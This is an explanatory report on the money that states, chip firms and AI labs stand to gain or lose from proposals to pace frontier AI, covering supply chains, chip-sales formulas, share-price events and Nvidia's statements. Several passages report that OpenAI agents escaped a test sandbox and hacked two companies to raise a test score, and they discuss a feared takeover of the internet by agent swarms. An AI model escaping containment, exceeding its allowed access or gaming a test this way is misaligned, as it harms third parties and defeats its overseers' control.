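# Economic stakes of states and chip firms in positions on slowing frontier AI

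## What would slowing frontier AI mean, and who has proposed it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The companies that develop them, known in the field as labs, release stronger models every few months. The best-known labs are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. During 2026 the heads of several labs came out in favour of slowing development because they think the models are gaining ability faster than anyone is learning to control them. President Trump and Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, reject the idea. Nearly everyone who has taken a position on either side stands to gain or lose money from the outcome.

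### The supply chain behind a model

Above all, a lab needs compute. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) defines compute as the chips, data centres and electricity a lab relies on, and distinguishes three uses for it: serving customers, research that makes the lab's models more capable, and research that makes them safer. All three draw on the same chips, so a rule against one use frees chips for the others.

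The chips come to the labs through a long chain of firms. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses those machines to fabricate chips that other companies design. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design AI accelerators, which are chips specialised for AI work, and pay TSMC to produce them. An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, a fast kind of memory that sits right beside the processor, and nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon fill data centres with the finished accelerators. Labs rent space there or build their own. (Google is a special case: it designs accelerators, runs data centres and owns a lab.)

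Money flows through the chain in the opposite direction, from AI labs to their suppliers. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the news outlet The Information that Anthropic alone entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of which run for years. Such spending pays for data centres, then for accelerators, memory and fabrication, and ultimately for ASML's machines. The governments behind the *Pax Silica Declaration*, a US-led statement on AI supply chains, expect economic value to flow through every level of the chain. A limit on what labs may do could therefore affect the finances of firms and governments that have never trained a model. The size of the effect would depend on what the limit forbids.

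### The forms a slowdown can take

A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in how fast frontier AI becomes more capable. A pause stops capability development for a time, whereas pacing lets it continue more slowly. The proposals use four main instruments, which restrict different things.

| Instrument | What it stops | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Training models beyond a set level of capability, for a set time | Selling existing models; safety research |
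| Cap on training compute | Training with more than a set amount of computing power | Training below the cap; serving customers |
| Waiting period between models | Using a new model to help build its successor, for a set number of days | The same research with older models; other uses of the new one |
| Test before release | Offering a model to the public until it passes | Training and, unless the rule extends to it, use inside the lab |

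During a pause, existing data centres would keep running and new ones would keep opening. In Gan's model, a lab that pauses capability research resumes it with more compute than it had before, and so makes up part of the lost time.

A cap on training compute is hard to set because better methods get more capability out of the same number of calculations. A fixed cap therefore slows progress without stopping it. The closest thing to a cap that Gan examines is a common rule on the share of compute that each lab may put into capability research. Gan's model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every domain. For an AI of given ability, the pace of progress rises with the square root of research compute, and installed compute doubles every six months. Halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent therefore lengthens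 the period only from 18 months to 22.1. The common rule that is best for the labs jointly would lengthen it to 69 months, which by Gan's formula requires a research share below 0.1 percent. Customers would get nearly all the remaining compute. Gan says the inputs describe a scenario and are not estimates, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the more general result is that a mild cap does very little when compute grows this fast.

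If a model must pass a test before release, the length of the delay depends on the result. The developer loses a few weeks of sales if the model passes at once, and may never earn anything from it if it fails. But such a test does not restrict what labs do internally beforehand, and they now use their own unreleased models to build the next ones.

### How the proposals developed

The first widely noticed proposal was a pause. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter under the title "Pause Giant AI Experiments". Its signers, Elon Musk among them, asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No leading lab did so. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, still thinks that was right. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*,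 the argument is that nobody could have put the extra time to use: the models of 2023 could neither act coherently in the world nor deceive anyone to speak of, and studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology on bacteria. (Anthropic, one should add, grew into one of the largest AI companies in the interval.)

By June 2026 Anthropic itself was raising the subject. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026) reports the company's view that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development. This stops short of calling for a pause, so the headline of SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) overstates the company's position.

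On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the breach forced the company to pause its model training, and that the industry might have to pace development so society could adapt.

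A week later, on July 28, employees of the labs published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by the time Willison (2026) wrote about it in early August. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described these as tools for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. The letter did not call for a slowdown, so a person could sign it and still oppose every existing proposal for one. Lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI safety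 went further in an early September statement from the New York State Assembly (2026), calling on the labs to agree on a shared pacing framework immediately.

Amodei's September essay turned preparation into a proposal to slow down now. It gives two reasons. Since about the summer, AI has sped up the building of the next generation of AI, a loop known as recursive self-improvement, and Amodei fears that it could outrun human understanding. The other reason is the OpenAI incident: a more capable swarm of agents, just as badly aligned with its developers' intentions, could in Amodei's view take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. The plan has three steps:

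1. Each lab gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, so that somebody can verify what it promises.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators immediately. The second step is harder, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree to, and Amodei concedes that parts of it would need government support. It also matters more, because in Gan's model, when one lab slows alone, its rivals slow only partly, and the risk falls by much less than under a rule that binds them all. Amodei rules out any halt to training. He hopes to gain "even an extra year or two" for safety research before models reach critical levels of capability. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s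 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also backs limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, which would affect firms in the supply chain.

Support came quickly, but in general terms. Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and promised the same access for evaluators, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*. Rosenbacke and colleagues record that Musk replied "Dario is right", while Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was more guarded, saying that the direction was right but the details still needed work. Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that none of the three helped to sketch those details. Their backing shows that the idea had become respectable among lab leaders, but not that they would accept any particular limit.

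On September 29, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name follows an executive order signed the same day, which replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes the four layers of control to which the companies committed themselves. Each company is to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding, carries no penalties, and is not supervised by any agency. The signers acknowledged that it "may make sense to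 codify these steps into laws", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

The accord contains no limit on speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms of the meeting as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Similarly, Gan calculates that audits may make each lab safer but leave its gain from speeding up unchanged, so the race continues at the same pace. That may be why Nvidia, a chip firm opposed to a slowdown, could sign the accord. Its signature is evidence of its attitude to audits but provides almost no evidence of its attitude to pacing.

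On November 30, Amodei (2026) made a more definite proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The principles do not include a compute cap. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, labs would assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, the government could block a model that independent testers found unsafe, and labs would have to meet safety thresholds before going further. The speed limit is a waiting period, possibly of 60 to 90 days, before a powerful new model may help develop its successor. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day version, which Amodei said could grow over time,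 according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect of the wait using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group that studies how fast AI might advance. It finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by about four months, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The delays are this short because research continues during the wait with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Gan takes several inputs from the same group, so the two papers are not independent evidence, but this point hardly needs a forecasting model to support it. On these figures, the proposal falls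 well short of the year or two that Amodei had hoped for in September.

Others object to the whole approach. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) likens the 14-day pledge to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban superintelligent AI outright.

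### What counts as an economic stake

An economic stake is what a party would gain or lose in money, jobs or tax income if frontier AI slowed. A slowdown might directly reduce Nvidia's accelerator sales, the tax a state collects from the chip factories it hosts, or the value of a pension fund's technology shares. Other stakes are indirect, because the slowdown affects income by changing something else first. A lab or country in second place gains time to catch up if a rule holds back the leader. A country with few chips of its own may worry about access, since it depends on what others are willing to sell. Security fits the definition less well, because a government that fears a rival's cyberattacks is not mainly concerned with money. But the damage and the defence spending both affect its budget, and officials tend to argue for safety and prosperity together.

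Governments often have several stakes at once. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that governments regulate companies they also depend on for their own operations and, in some cases, for investment and taxes.

A party's stake in a slowdown can also depend on the form it takes and who else it binds. A lab that slows alone risks losing its customers to a rival. If a common rule slows every lab equally, their relative positions stay the same and the loss is much smaller. Amodei appeals to this difference in his September essay when he promises time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead.

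Chip firms have a reason to doubt that AI is dangerous, and a leading lab has a reason to like rules that its smaller rivals would struggle to meet. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. Either party may still be right, and may know more about the matter than its critics do. These interests matter most when outsiders have to take someone's word for a claim. Amodei's forecast of what a swarm of agents could do within a year rests partly on experience inside a lab, so it is fair to ask what he stands to gain. But any reader can follow the reasoning behind the objection that research continues with the older model during a waiting period, so its merit doesn't depend on who paid for it.

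## How would a slowdown affect chip sales?

A rule that slows frontier AI would apply to labs rather than chip firms. It would cost chip firms money only if labs responded by ordering less compute. Even then, the loss would reach chip firms only after the change had passed through the chain of contracts between labs and suppliers such as South Korean memory makers. Some forms of slowdown would cut orders sharply, while others would barely change what labs buy.

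### From a rule on labs to a chip order

Suppose a government limits the compute that a lab may use for capability research. The lab can move the spare chips to other work, such as answering customers' requests, or it can do without them. If it moves them, no order changes. If it does without them, it has to look at its rental contracts, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks computing power.)

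Those contracts are hard to leave. Before its stock market listing, Anthropic disclosed commitments of about $895.4 billion to buy and lease compute, half of it falling before December 2030, The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* reports. Reuters, working from an earlier draft with a lower total, found that about 80 percent of the spending either could not be canceled or was owed regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. A slowdown would therefore affect future contracts well before existing ones. The largest exception in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* is a deal to rent Nvidia chips from SpaceXAI, the AI arm of SpaceX, for about $3.1 billion a month, which either side can end on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Ending it would cost Nvidia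 nothing at first, since SpaceXAI would still have the chips and would need to find another customer for them.

A cloud company that expects fewer new contracts postpones data centres and orders fewer accelerators. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which supplies Google-designed accelerators, then order less fabrication from TSMC and buy less high-bandwidth memory. SK Hynix has the most to lose among the memory makers. It earned half of all high-bandwidth memory revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to an estimate in IBTimes AU's *SK Hynix ADRs Fall More Than 6% as Memory Rally Breaks*. Its long-term agreements with about ten key customers would delay the loss.

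A slowdown would reach equipment makers such as ASML last, but their sales could fall by a larger proportion than chip sales. Chip makers buy machines mainly to expand, so equipment orders depend on how fast chip output is growing. If a memory firm adds 10 percent to its capacity instead of a planned 20, its output still rises but its spending on expansion halves. Similarly, a lab that held its research compute constant could keep all its chips running while buying almost none for research, except replacements.

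A cap on a lab's total research compute cuts chip orders most directly. A cap on the size of a single training run covers less spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two Chinese labs, Z.ai and MiniMax. The runs that produced released models took 9.6 percent of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3 and 22.6 percent at the Chinese labs in roughly the following year. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and models that the labs never released. But many experiments are preparation for a large run, so a lab barred from doing the run might drop some of those too.

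A waiting period like the one Amodei proposes gives a lab little reason to return chips, because research and sales continue during the wait.

### How labs divide their compute

The potential cost of a limit on research depends on how much of labs' compute goes to research. Labs seldom publish this share, but estimates and Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of it.

| Lab and period | Research, training and internal use | Serving users |
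|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About three quarters | About a quarter |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About 60% | About 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least 66% | At most 34% |

Gan (2026) collects the OpenAI figures in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. The Anthropic figure for 2025 comes from Epoch AI, which put research compute at $4.1 billion and compute for serving customers at roughly $2.7 billion. For 2026, Tom's Hardware used Anthropic's filing, which showed $8.95 billion spent on compute in six months, including $2.38 billion for paying customers and at most $640 million for free users.

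OpenAI's research share fell while Anthropic's seems to have risen, in a period when Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the last one counts Claude's work for Anthropic's own staff as research. Anthropic states that customer demand exceeds the compute it has, so the small share for customers reflects how it chose to ration chips rather than low demand.

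Companies other than the frontier labs also buy AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five labs with the most compute together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest went to other uses, including smaller developers' models and social media recommendation systems. If research takes half to two thirds of the five labs' compute, their frontier development uses at most a quarter to a third of the world total. Its share of new chip sales is probably somewhat higher, since OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than everyone else.

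### A formula for lost sales

A simple formula combines these quantities:

**Lost revenue = R × a × s × d × (1 − o)**

- R is the chip firm's revenue.
- a is the share of that revenue that comes from AI.
- s is the share of the AI revenue that serves frontier development.
- d is the proportion by which the slowdown cuts purchases for frontier development. If a lab keeps its chips and uses them for customers, d is smaller.
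- o is the part of those lost purchases that other buyers take up.

A hypothetical firm has revenue of 100 (R = 100), of which 80 comes from AI (a = 0.8). Frontier development accounts for 40 percent of the AI revenue (s = 0.4), or 32. A slowdown halves these purchases (d = 0.5), which removes 16. Other buyers take half of what the labs no longer buy (o = 0.5), so the firm loses 8. The inputs here and in the table below are illustrative. The table keeps R at 100 and a at 0.8.

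| Case | s | d | o | Lost revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Same cut while chips are scarce | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Same cut while chips are plentiful | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 14.4 |
| Labs buy nothing for research, chips plentiful | 0.4 | 1 | 0.1 | 28.8 |
| Cap that affects only final training runs | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Waiting period between models | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

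The second and third cases differ only in o, but the loss is nine times as large in the third. At present o is probably high. When buyers are already queuing for chips, an order that one lab gives up goes to the next in line, and the chip firm sells as much as before. There is good evidence of a queue. Epoch AI reported in May that the price of an hour's use of an AI chip had risen by about 30 percent during the year. The Tribune reports that Anthropic took $5 billion of compute on short-term contracts in the third quarter, at prices high enough to push it back into an operating loss. A company that pays such prices for extra chips would also use any chips freed by a limit on research. In its filing, which Gan quotes, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool". But it also warns there that some of its leased hardware may turn out to suit its needs badly, so chips chosen for training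 could be less useful for serving customers.

The formula leaves out prices, which matter particularly for memory. SK Hynix kept 76 percent of its second-quarter revenue as operating profit, according to IBTimes AU. A manufacturer probably couldn't earn that much unless its customers were competing for every chip. If a slowdown freed enough chips to end the shortage, prices would fall on all sales, including those to buyers unconnected to frontier AI. In the starting case, the firm still has AI revenue of 72. A 10 percent fall in prices would take away another 7.2 and nearly double the loss.

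Chip firms and many investors argue that demand would hold. *Amodei's AI slowdown call is unlikely to dent chip demand* (Liu, 2026) reports this as the view of industry sources in the days after the September essay. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, made the usual argument on American television that people will need chips to run existing models however slowly new ones arrive (박, 2026, *AI 속도조절론 반박한 브로드컴 CEO "칩 수요 안 꺾여"*, in Korean). The analyst KC Rajkumar checked suppliers of processors, memory and equipment and found no cancelled orders, according to finanzen.net's *KI-Aktien wie Micron, NVIDIA, AMD und Co. erholen sich*. Rajkumar also pointed out that Amodei never calls for fewer data centres in the essay.

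The lack of cancellations is weak evidence, because Rajkumar published the check within days of the essay. With contracts as rigid as Anthropic's, nobody would have cancelled that soon, even if a slowdown were going to reduce orders later. The queue for chips is better evidence, but it supports the claim mainly for the next year or so. After that, orders depend on whether labs can pay. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver in full. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion annualized, so revenue must grow by half to cover those five deals. If customers pay more mainly because the models keep improving, slower improvement would reduce both that growth and the next round of chip orders.

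Investors disagree about this longer-term effect. In The Business Times' *AI slowdown calls from Anthropic, OpenAI may weigh on chip stocks*, Charu Chanana of Saxo Markets says technology shares are priced for a relentless pace of model development. Billy Leung of Global X thinks a slower pace would help, because companies would have longer to earn money from what they have already built. Both effects could be real, and no lab has slowed down long enough to show which is larger.

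### The share-price falls of autumn 2026

Share prices reflect what investors expect chip firms to earn, so they offer a possible test of how a slowdown would affect sales. Amodei called for a slowdown on Saturday, 12 September. On Monday, 14 September, SK Hynix fell 6.4 percent, Samsung 4.1 percent and the KOSPI, South Korea's main share index, 3.3 percent. The Korea Times' *KOSPI falls below 6,700 on AI growth, oil, rate concerns* (2026) listed fear of slower AI development first among the causes. In New York, Broadcom fell 4.8 percent.

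But investors had other reasons to sell that day. US core inflation for August had exceeded forecasts, the Federal Reserve was about to decide on interest rates, and Brent crude was above $108 a barrel. Higher interest rates usually depress the shares of firms whose profits lie far in the future, and they help banks, whose shares rose in Seoul while chip shares fell. The decline had also started before the essay. The Korea Herald's *Stocks extend losing streak to 4th session on external uncertainties* (2026) reports that Tuesday was the KOSPI's fourth losing session in a row and that the first was on 10 September. By 22 September, both the index and SK Hynix were above their levels on the Friday before the essay, based on the closing prices in The Korea Times' *KOSPI loses early gains as US tech rally fails to lift market* (2026).

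Korean chip shares fell at least as far on days when reporters did not mention a call to slow AI. The Korea Times' *KOSPI tumbles back below 7,000 in 'Black Thursday' rout* (2026) attributed the losses on 16 July to delayed data centres and a planned share sale by CXMT, a Chinese memory maker. IBTimes AU's *South Korean KOSPI Falls 2.7 Percent to 6,889.74 After Holiday* cited interest rates and the Middle East for the fall on 28 September. The Bloomberg report in Mint on 13 October mentioned technical progress at CXMT and fears about how firms would finance the AI build-out. The Straits Times' *‘Brutal session’ for chip stocks shows AI trade is turning* added rising bond yields and a $5 billion share offering that Firmus, a data-centre company, had shelved. IBTimes AU's *South Korea's KOSPI Falls More Than 7 Percent* (2026) describes another fall two days later, after high US inflation figures.

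| Date in 2026 | Fall in SK Hynix | Fall in KOSPI | Main reasons reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | 11.5% | 6.4% | Data-centre delays, Chinese competition |
| 14 September | 6.4% | 3.3% | Amodei's call, US inflation, oil |
| 28 September | 5.1% | 2.7% | US interest rates, Middle East |
| 13 October | More than 8% | About 7% | Financing, Chinese competition |
| 15 October (during trading) | More than 10% | 7.8% | US inflation, doubts about AI profits |

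Economists use a method called an event study to separate the effect of one piece of news from everything else. They take a long run of ordinary trading days, often several months, and estimate how a share usually moves with the market. From this they calculate the return to expect on the day of the news. What remains is the abnormal return:

**Abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)**

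Here β is the percentage by which the share price typically moves when the market moves by one percent, and α is its average daily drift. An abnormal return counts as evidence only if it is large compared with the share's normal daily variation. The method also requires that investors did not expect the news, that its timing is clear, and that nothing else important to the firm happened in the same period. Several similar events provide much better evidence than one, because the effects of unrelated news tend to cancel out.

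The September fall meets few of these conditions. Anthropic had talked of slowing down since June, so Amodei's essay was only partly a surprise. The KOSPI opened 3.1 percent lower on the Monday and hardly moved afterwards, which is consistent with a reaction to weekend news but doesn't show which news mattered. The result also depends heavily on β. On 28 September SK Hynix fell 1.87 times as much as the KOSPI. If that is its usual ratio and α is near zero, the index alone accounts for 6.1 points of SK Hynix's fall on 14 September, leaving a quarter of a point that the essay could explain. On 15 October the ratio was only about 1.3, which would leave 2.1 points. Two days are too few to choose between these figures. The KOSPI is also a poor benchmark because Samsung and SK Hynix dominate it, so damage to chip firms lowers the index that is supposed to represent the rest of the market.

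Even a share price drop clearly caused by the essay would not show how much a slowdown would cost a chip firm, because the drop also depends on how much more likely the essay made a slowdown seem. If the essay did take 2.1 percent off SK Hynix's share price, investors expected a slowdown to destroy about 21 percent of the company's value if the essay raised the perceived chance of one by ten percentage points, or about 4 percent if it raised the chance by fifty points.

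On 5 November, two days after the US elections, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks the largest chip firms, fell by about 10 percent during trading. According to Kollmann, in *AMD CEO Lisa Su Calls This Market Moment ‘Short-Sighted’ on AI Spending*, candidates who opposed new data centres had won races in Texas and Georgia, and investors feared that a Congress under Democratic control could slow the build-out. Qualcomm had also reported disappointing sales of smartphone chips, and doubts about AI spending had been growing for weeks, so this day, like the others, does not isolate the effect of a possible slowdown. Still, a ban on building data centres would hurt chip firms more than most limits on labs. Without enough buildings to house the chips, other buyers cannot replace the labs, and o falls towards zero. The ban would also affect chips for every purpose, not only for frontier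 development.

### Chip sales during a pause

Chips bought by other buyers still exist, which creates a problem for an international pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that both stop capability research and continue safety research. One is six months behind. If it secretly resumed capability research at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's level. It would need more than six months because four fifths of its earlier progress came from adopting the leader's discoveries, and fewer of those are left to adopt as the gap narrows.

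Meanwhile both countries keep installing chips. If compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's study of competing labs, a given model can do research twice as fast after a year. A country that starts cheating 12 months into the pause therefore catches up in 8.61 months, and one that starts after 24 months catches up in 5.74. The gap between the two countries' models hasn't changed, but the time the leader has to discover the cheating and respond has more than halved.

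In Gan's model, the inspection needed to make cheating unattractive is inversely proportional to the response time, and neither country will pay more for inspection than it gains from the agreement. In the worked example, the cost of inspection reaches that limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.89 months. After that, at least one country does better by refusing the deal. If compute doubles every three months, the agreement lasts only 10.9 months. If inspection costs twice as much, the agreement is ruled out from the start.

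Gan chose the values behind these dates for illustration, and real compute seems to be growing more slowly than the example assumes. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts its growth at 2.6 times a year, or doubling about every nine months. More fundamentally, Gan acknowledges that in the example, a follower that cheats from the start and overtakes the paused leader still reaches the final level of capability second, once the leader resumes on schedule. The argument therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country could use it before its rival recovered. If so, almost any model where more compute speeds up research would show an effect in the same direction.

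High demand from other buyers thus protects chip firms during a pause but also shortens the time the pause is likely to hold. Chips in third countries do not help a cheater unless it can use them from abroad, so limiting sales only to the country that is behind would cost suppliers less than a general limit. The narrower limit would achieve little at first, however. In Gan's model, halving the growth of that country's research capacity lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3, although the benefit should increase as the pause goes on.

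Stopping the growth of compute everywhere would keep the response time from shrinking, but it would cost chip firms far more than a pause in research. In the formula, s and d become 1 and o becomes 0, so a firm with revenue of 100 loses all 80 that it earns from AI. A chip firm might therefore tolerate a pause in research but strongly oppose a pause of this kind. Gan's preferred remedies would not reduce chip sales. Halving the cost of inspection extends the agreement in the example from 18.9 months to 31.8, and a verified commitment by both countries to the same safety research extends it to 25.5. Chip firms that expect a pause therefore have a commercial reason to help make inspection cheaper.

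## What have chip firms said about slowing AI?

Most of what chip firms have said about slowing AI comes from Jensen Huang, who co-founded Nvidia and ran it from the beginning until he resigned on 12 November 2026. In September, after Amodei's essay, he argued against a slowdown at conferences, on television and in a podcast interview of nearly two hours. Executives at other chip firms have talked mainly about demand, which doesn't show whether they want AI to slow down.

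### Huang's statements in order

Huang disliked the tone of AI warnings well before the September debate. At Nvidia's technology conference in March, someone asked him how Anthropic could have better handled its contract dispute with the Pentagon. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia’s Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026) quotes part of his answer: "Warning is good, scaring is less good."

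On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, Huang spoke at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, a conference run by technology investors. President Trump phoned while Huang was on stage, and Huang put him on speakerphone. Trump called the fear of AI a hoax and said that opposition to AI helped people who did not want America to succeed, possibly including China. "We're not going to let that happen, sir," Huang replied, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit*. At the same event, Huang praised the courage of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI, as NDTV's *Hoax* reports. Huang also discussed labs that feel their company is out of control, and Business Standard's *I'm telling you, it's a hoax* quotes him as saying, "Pausing, pacing, those are all voluntary things they could do."

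The next day he appeared at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference, where Amodei was also a guest. "The market forces are already there. We don't need any new laws," he said, according to Business Today. He advised labs to run as fast as they could, but to "take a pause and make sure you get it right" if the company was out of control or the product was not going to be safe, as quoted in TechRadar's *'We're going through a new industrial revolution'*. He later said on CNBC that exempting labs from competition law so that they could coordinate on safety was completely unnecessary, according to iXBT's *«Нам не нужны новые законы»* (2026, in Russian).

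Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's remark that drew most attention came on 18 September, when he said, "We should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else." CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* took its headline from the remark. Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown* reports that the interviewer had asked both whether AI should slow down and what that would do to America's position against China, so "anybody else" may have meant other countries as much as other companies. Huang added that Nvidia would never ship a product before it was ready, and he put the chance of the world ending in 2030 at zero.

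### Whether the position hardened

At the All-In Summit on 14 September, Huang told labs to pace themselves if they felt out of control. The CBS interview was only four days apart from that remark, and at Dreamforce, between the two, he advised both pacing and going as fast as possible. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026), an article in The Next Web, argues that his position hardened within weeks, from the first piece of advice to the second. It wrongly dates the summit remark to August, while The Next Web's own report by Stanciuc places it at the summit.

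He kept the exception in a later interview with the podcast host Ezra Klein, which the New York Times released on 23 September. Huang said that if a lab had no way to contain its experiments, "we have to shut the labs down", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*. That goes further than pacing. Huang let a lab stop itself, or even demanded it, in all of these appearances, but he did not accept a rule that would slow the whole industry in any of them.

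The zero was new, but it conflicts with the labs' warnings less than it seems to. Business Standard reports that one departing Anthropic researcher put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Most of that decade falls after 2030, so a person could believe both figures. It is also unclear how far Huang agreed with Trump. Dina writes that he declined to call the fears a hoax. NDTV reports that he said Trump had seen through the complexities of the issue, whereas 龙, in *黄仁勋发声*, a Chinese account of the summit, reports that he said Trump could see through the hoax.

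Huang's views may no longer be Nvidia's. Euronews' *Nvidia beats forecasts and rules out Huang’s return as CEO* (2026) reports that the company has ruled out his return and that its finance chief, Colette Kress, is running it for now. Huang also left before Amodei's 30 November proposal for a waiting period between models, so his September statements oppose an industry-wide slowdown in general but do not address that proposal, the most specific version of one.

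### Safety as an engineering problem

Huang told Klein that an AI agent is software that plans its way towards an objective somebody has given it, and that engineers have managed programs that work together for decades. According to *黄仁勋最新访谈* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese account of the interview, he saw two faults in the OpenAI breach. The test environment failed to contain the agents, and an agent whose objective is incomplete will naturally take the most direct path to its reward. In his view, engineers can remedy such faults with isolation, testing, and a release process that holds a product back until it passes.

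Huang calls speed versus safety "a false choice" because he sees testing as part of making a product, so an unsafe technology is not an advanced one. He gives the example of Nvidia, which he says spends about 80 percent of its effort on verification, meaning checks that a design works as intended, and 20 percent on the design itself. He estimates that AI labs do roughly the reverse, with 80 percent going to capability and 20 percent to safety evaluation (董, *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火*, in Chinese). He thinks they should gradually reverse that ratio.

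Taken literally, Huang's advice would slow AI considerably. A lab that cut its capability work from 80 to 20 percent would keep a quarter of it. In Gan's model of competing labs, cutting research compute to a quarter halves the pace and would lengthen the 18-month period in Gan's example to about 26.6 months. That delay of about eight and a half months is roughly twice what Gould and Bostock estimate, using a different model, for a 60-day waiting period. Huang's percentages are rough and cover staff and money as well as compute, so the calculation shows only the order of magnitude. Still, he is recommending something close to what the labs' critics want, provided that each lab does it voluntarily. Nvidia would lose little, since labs run safety tests on the same accelerators.

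Klein's main objection was that a lab that slowed down alone would be passed by its rivals, and that the United States has the same problem with China. Huang disagreed. "These are companies with agency," Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying. He argued that a carmaker can decide not to sell a car it knows is unsafe, and that nobody is forcing labs to launch products they have not tested.

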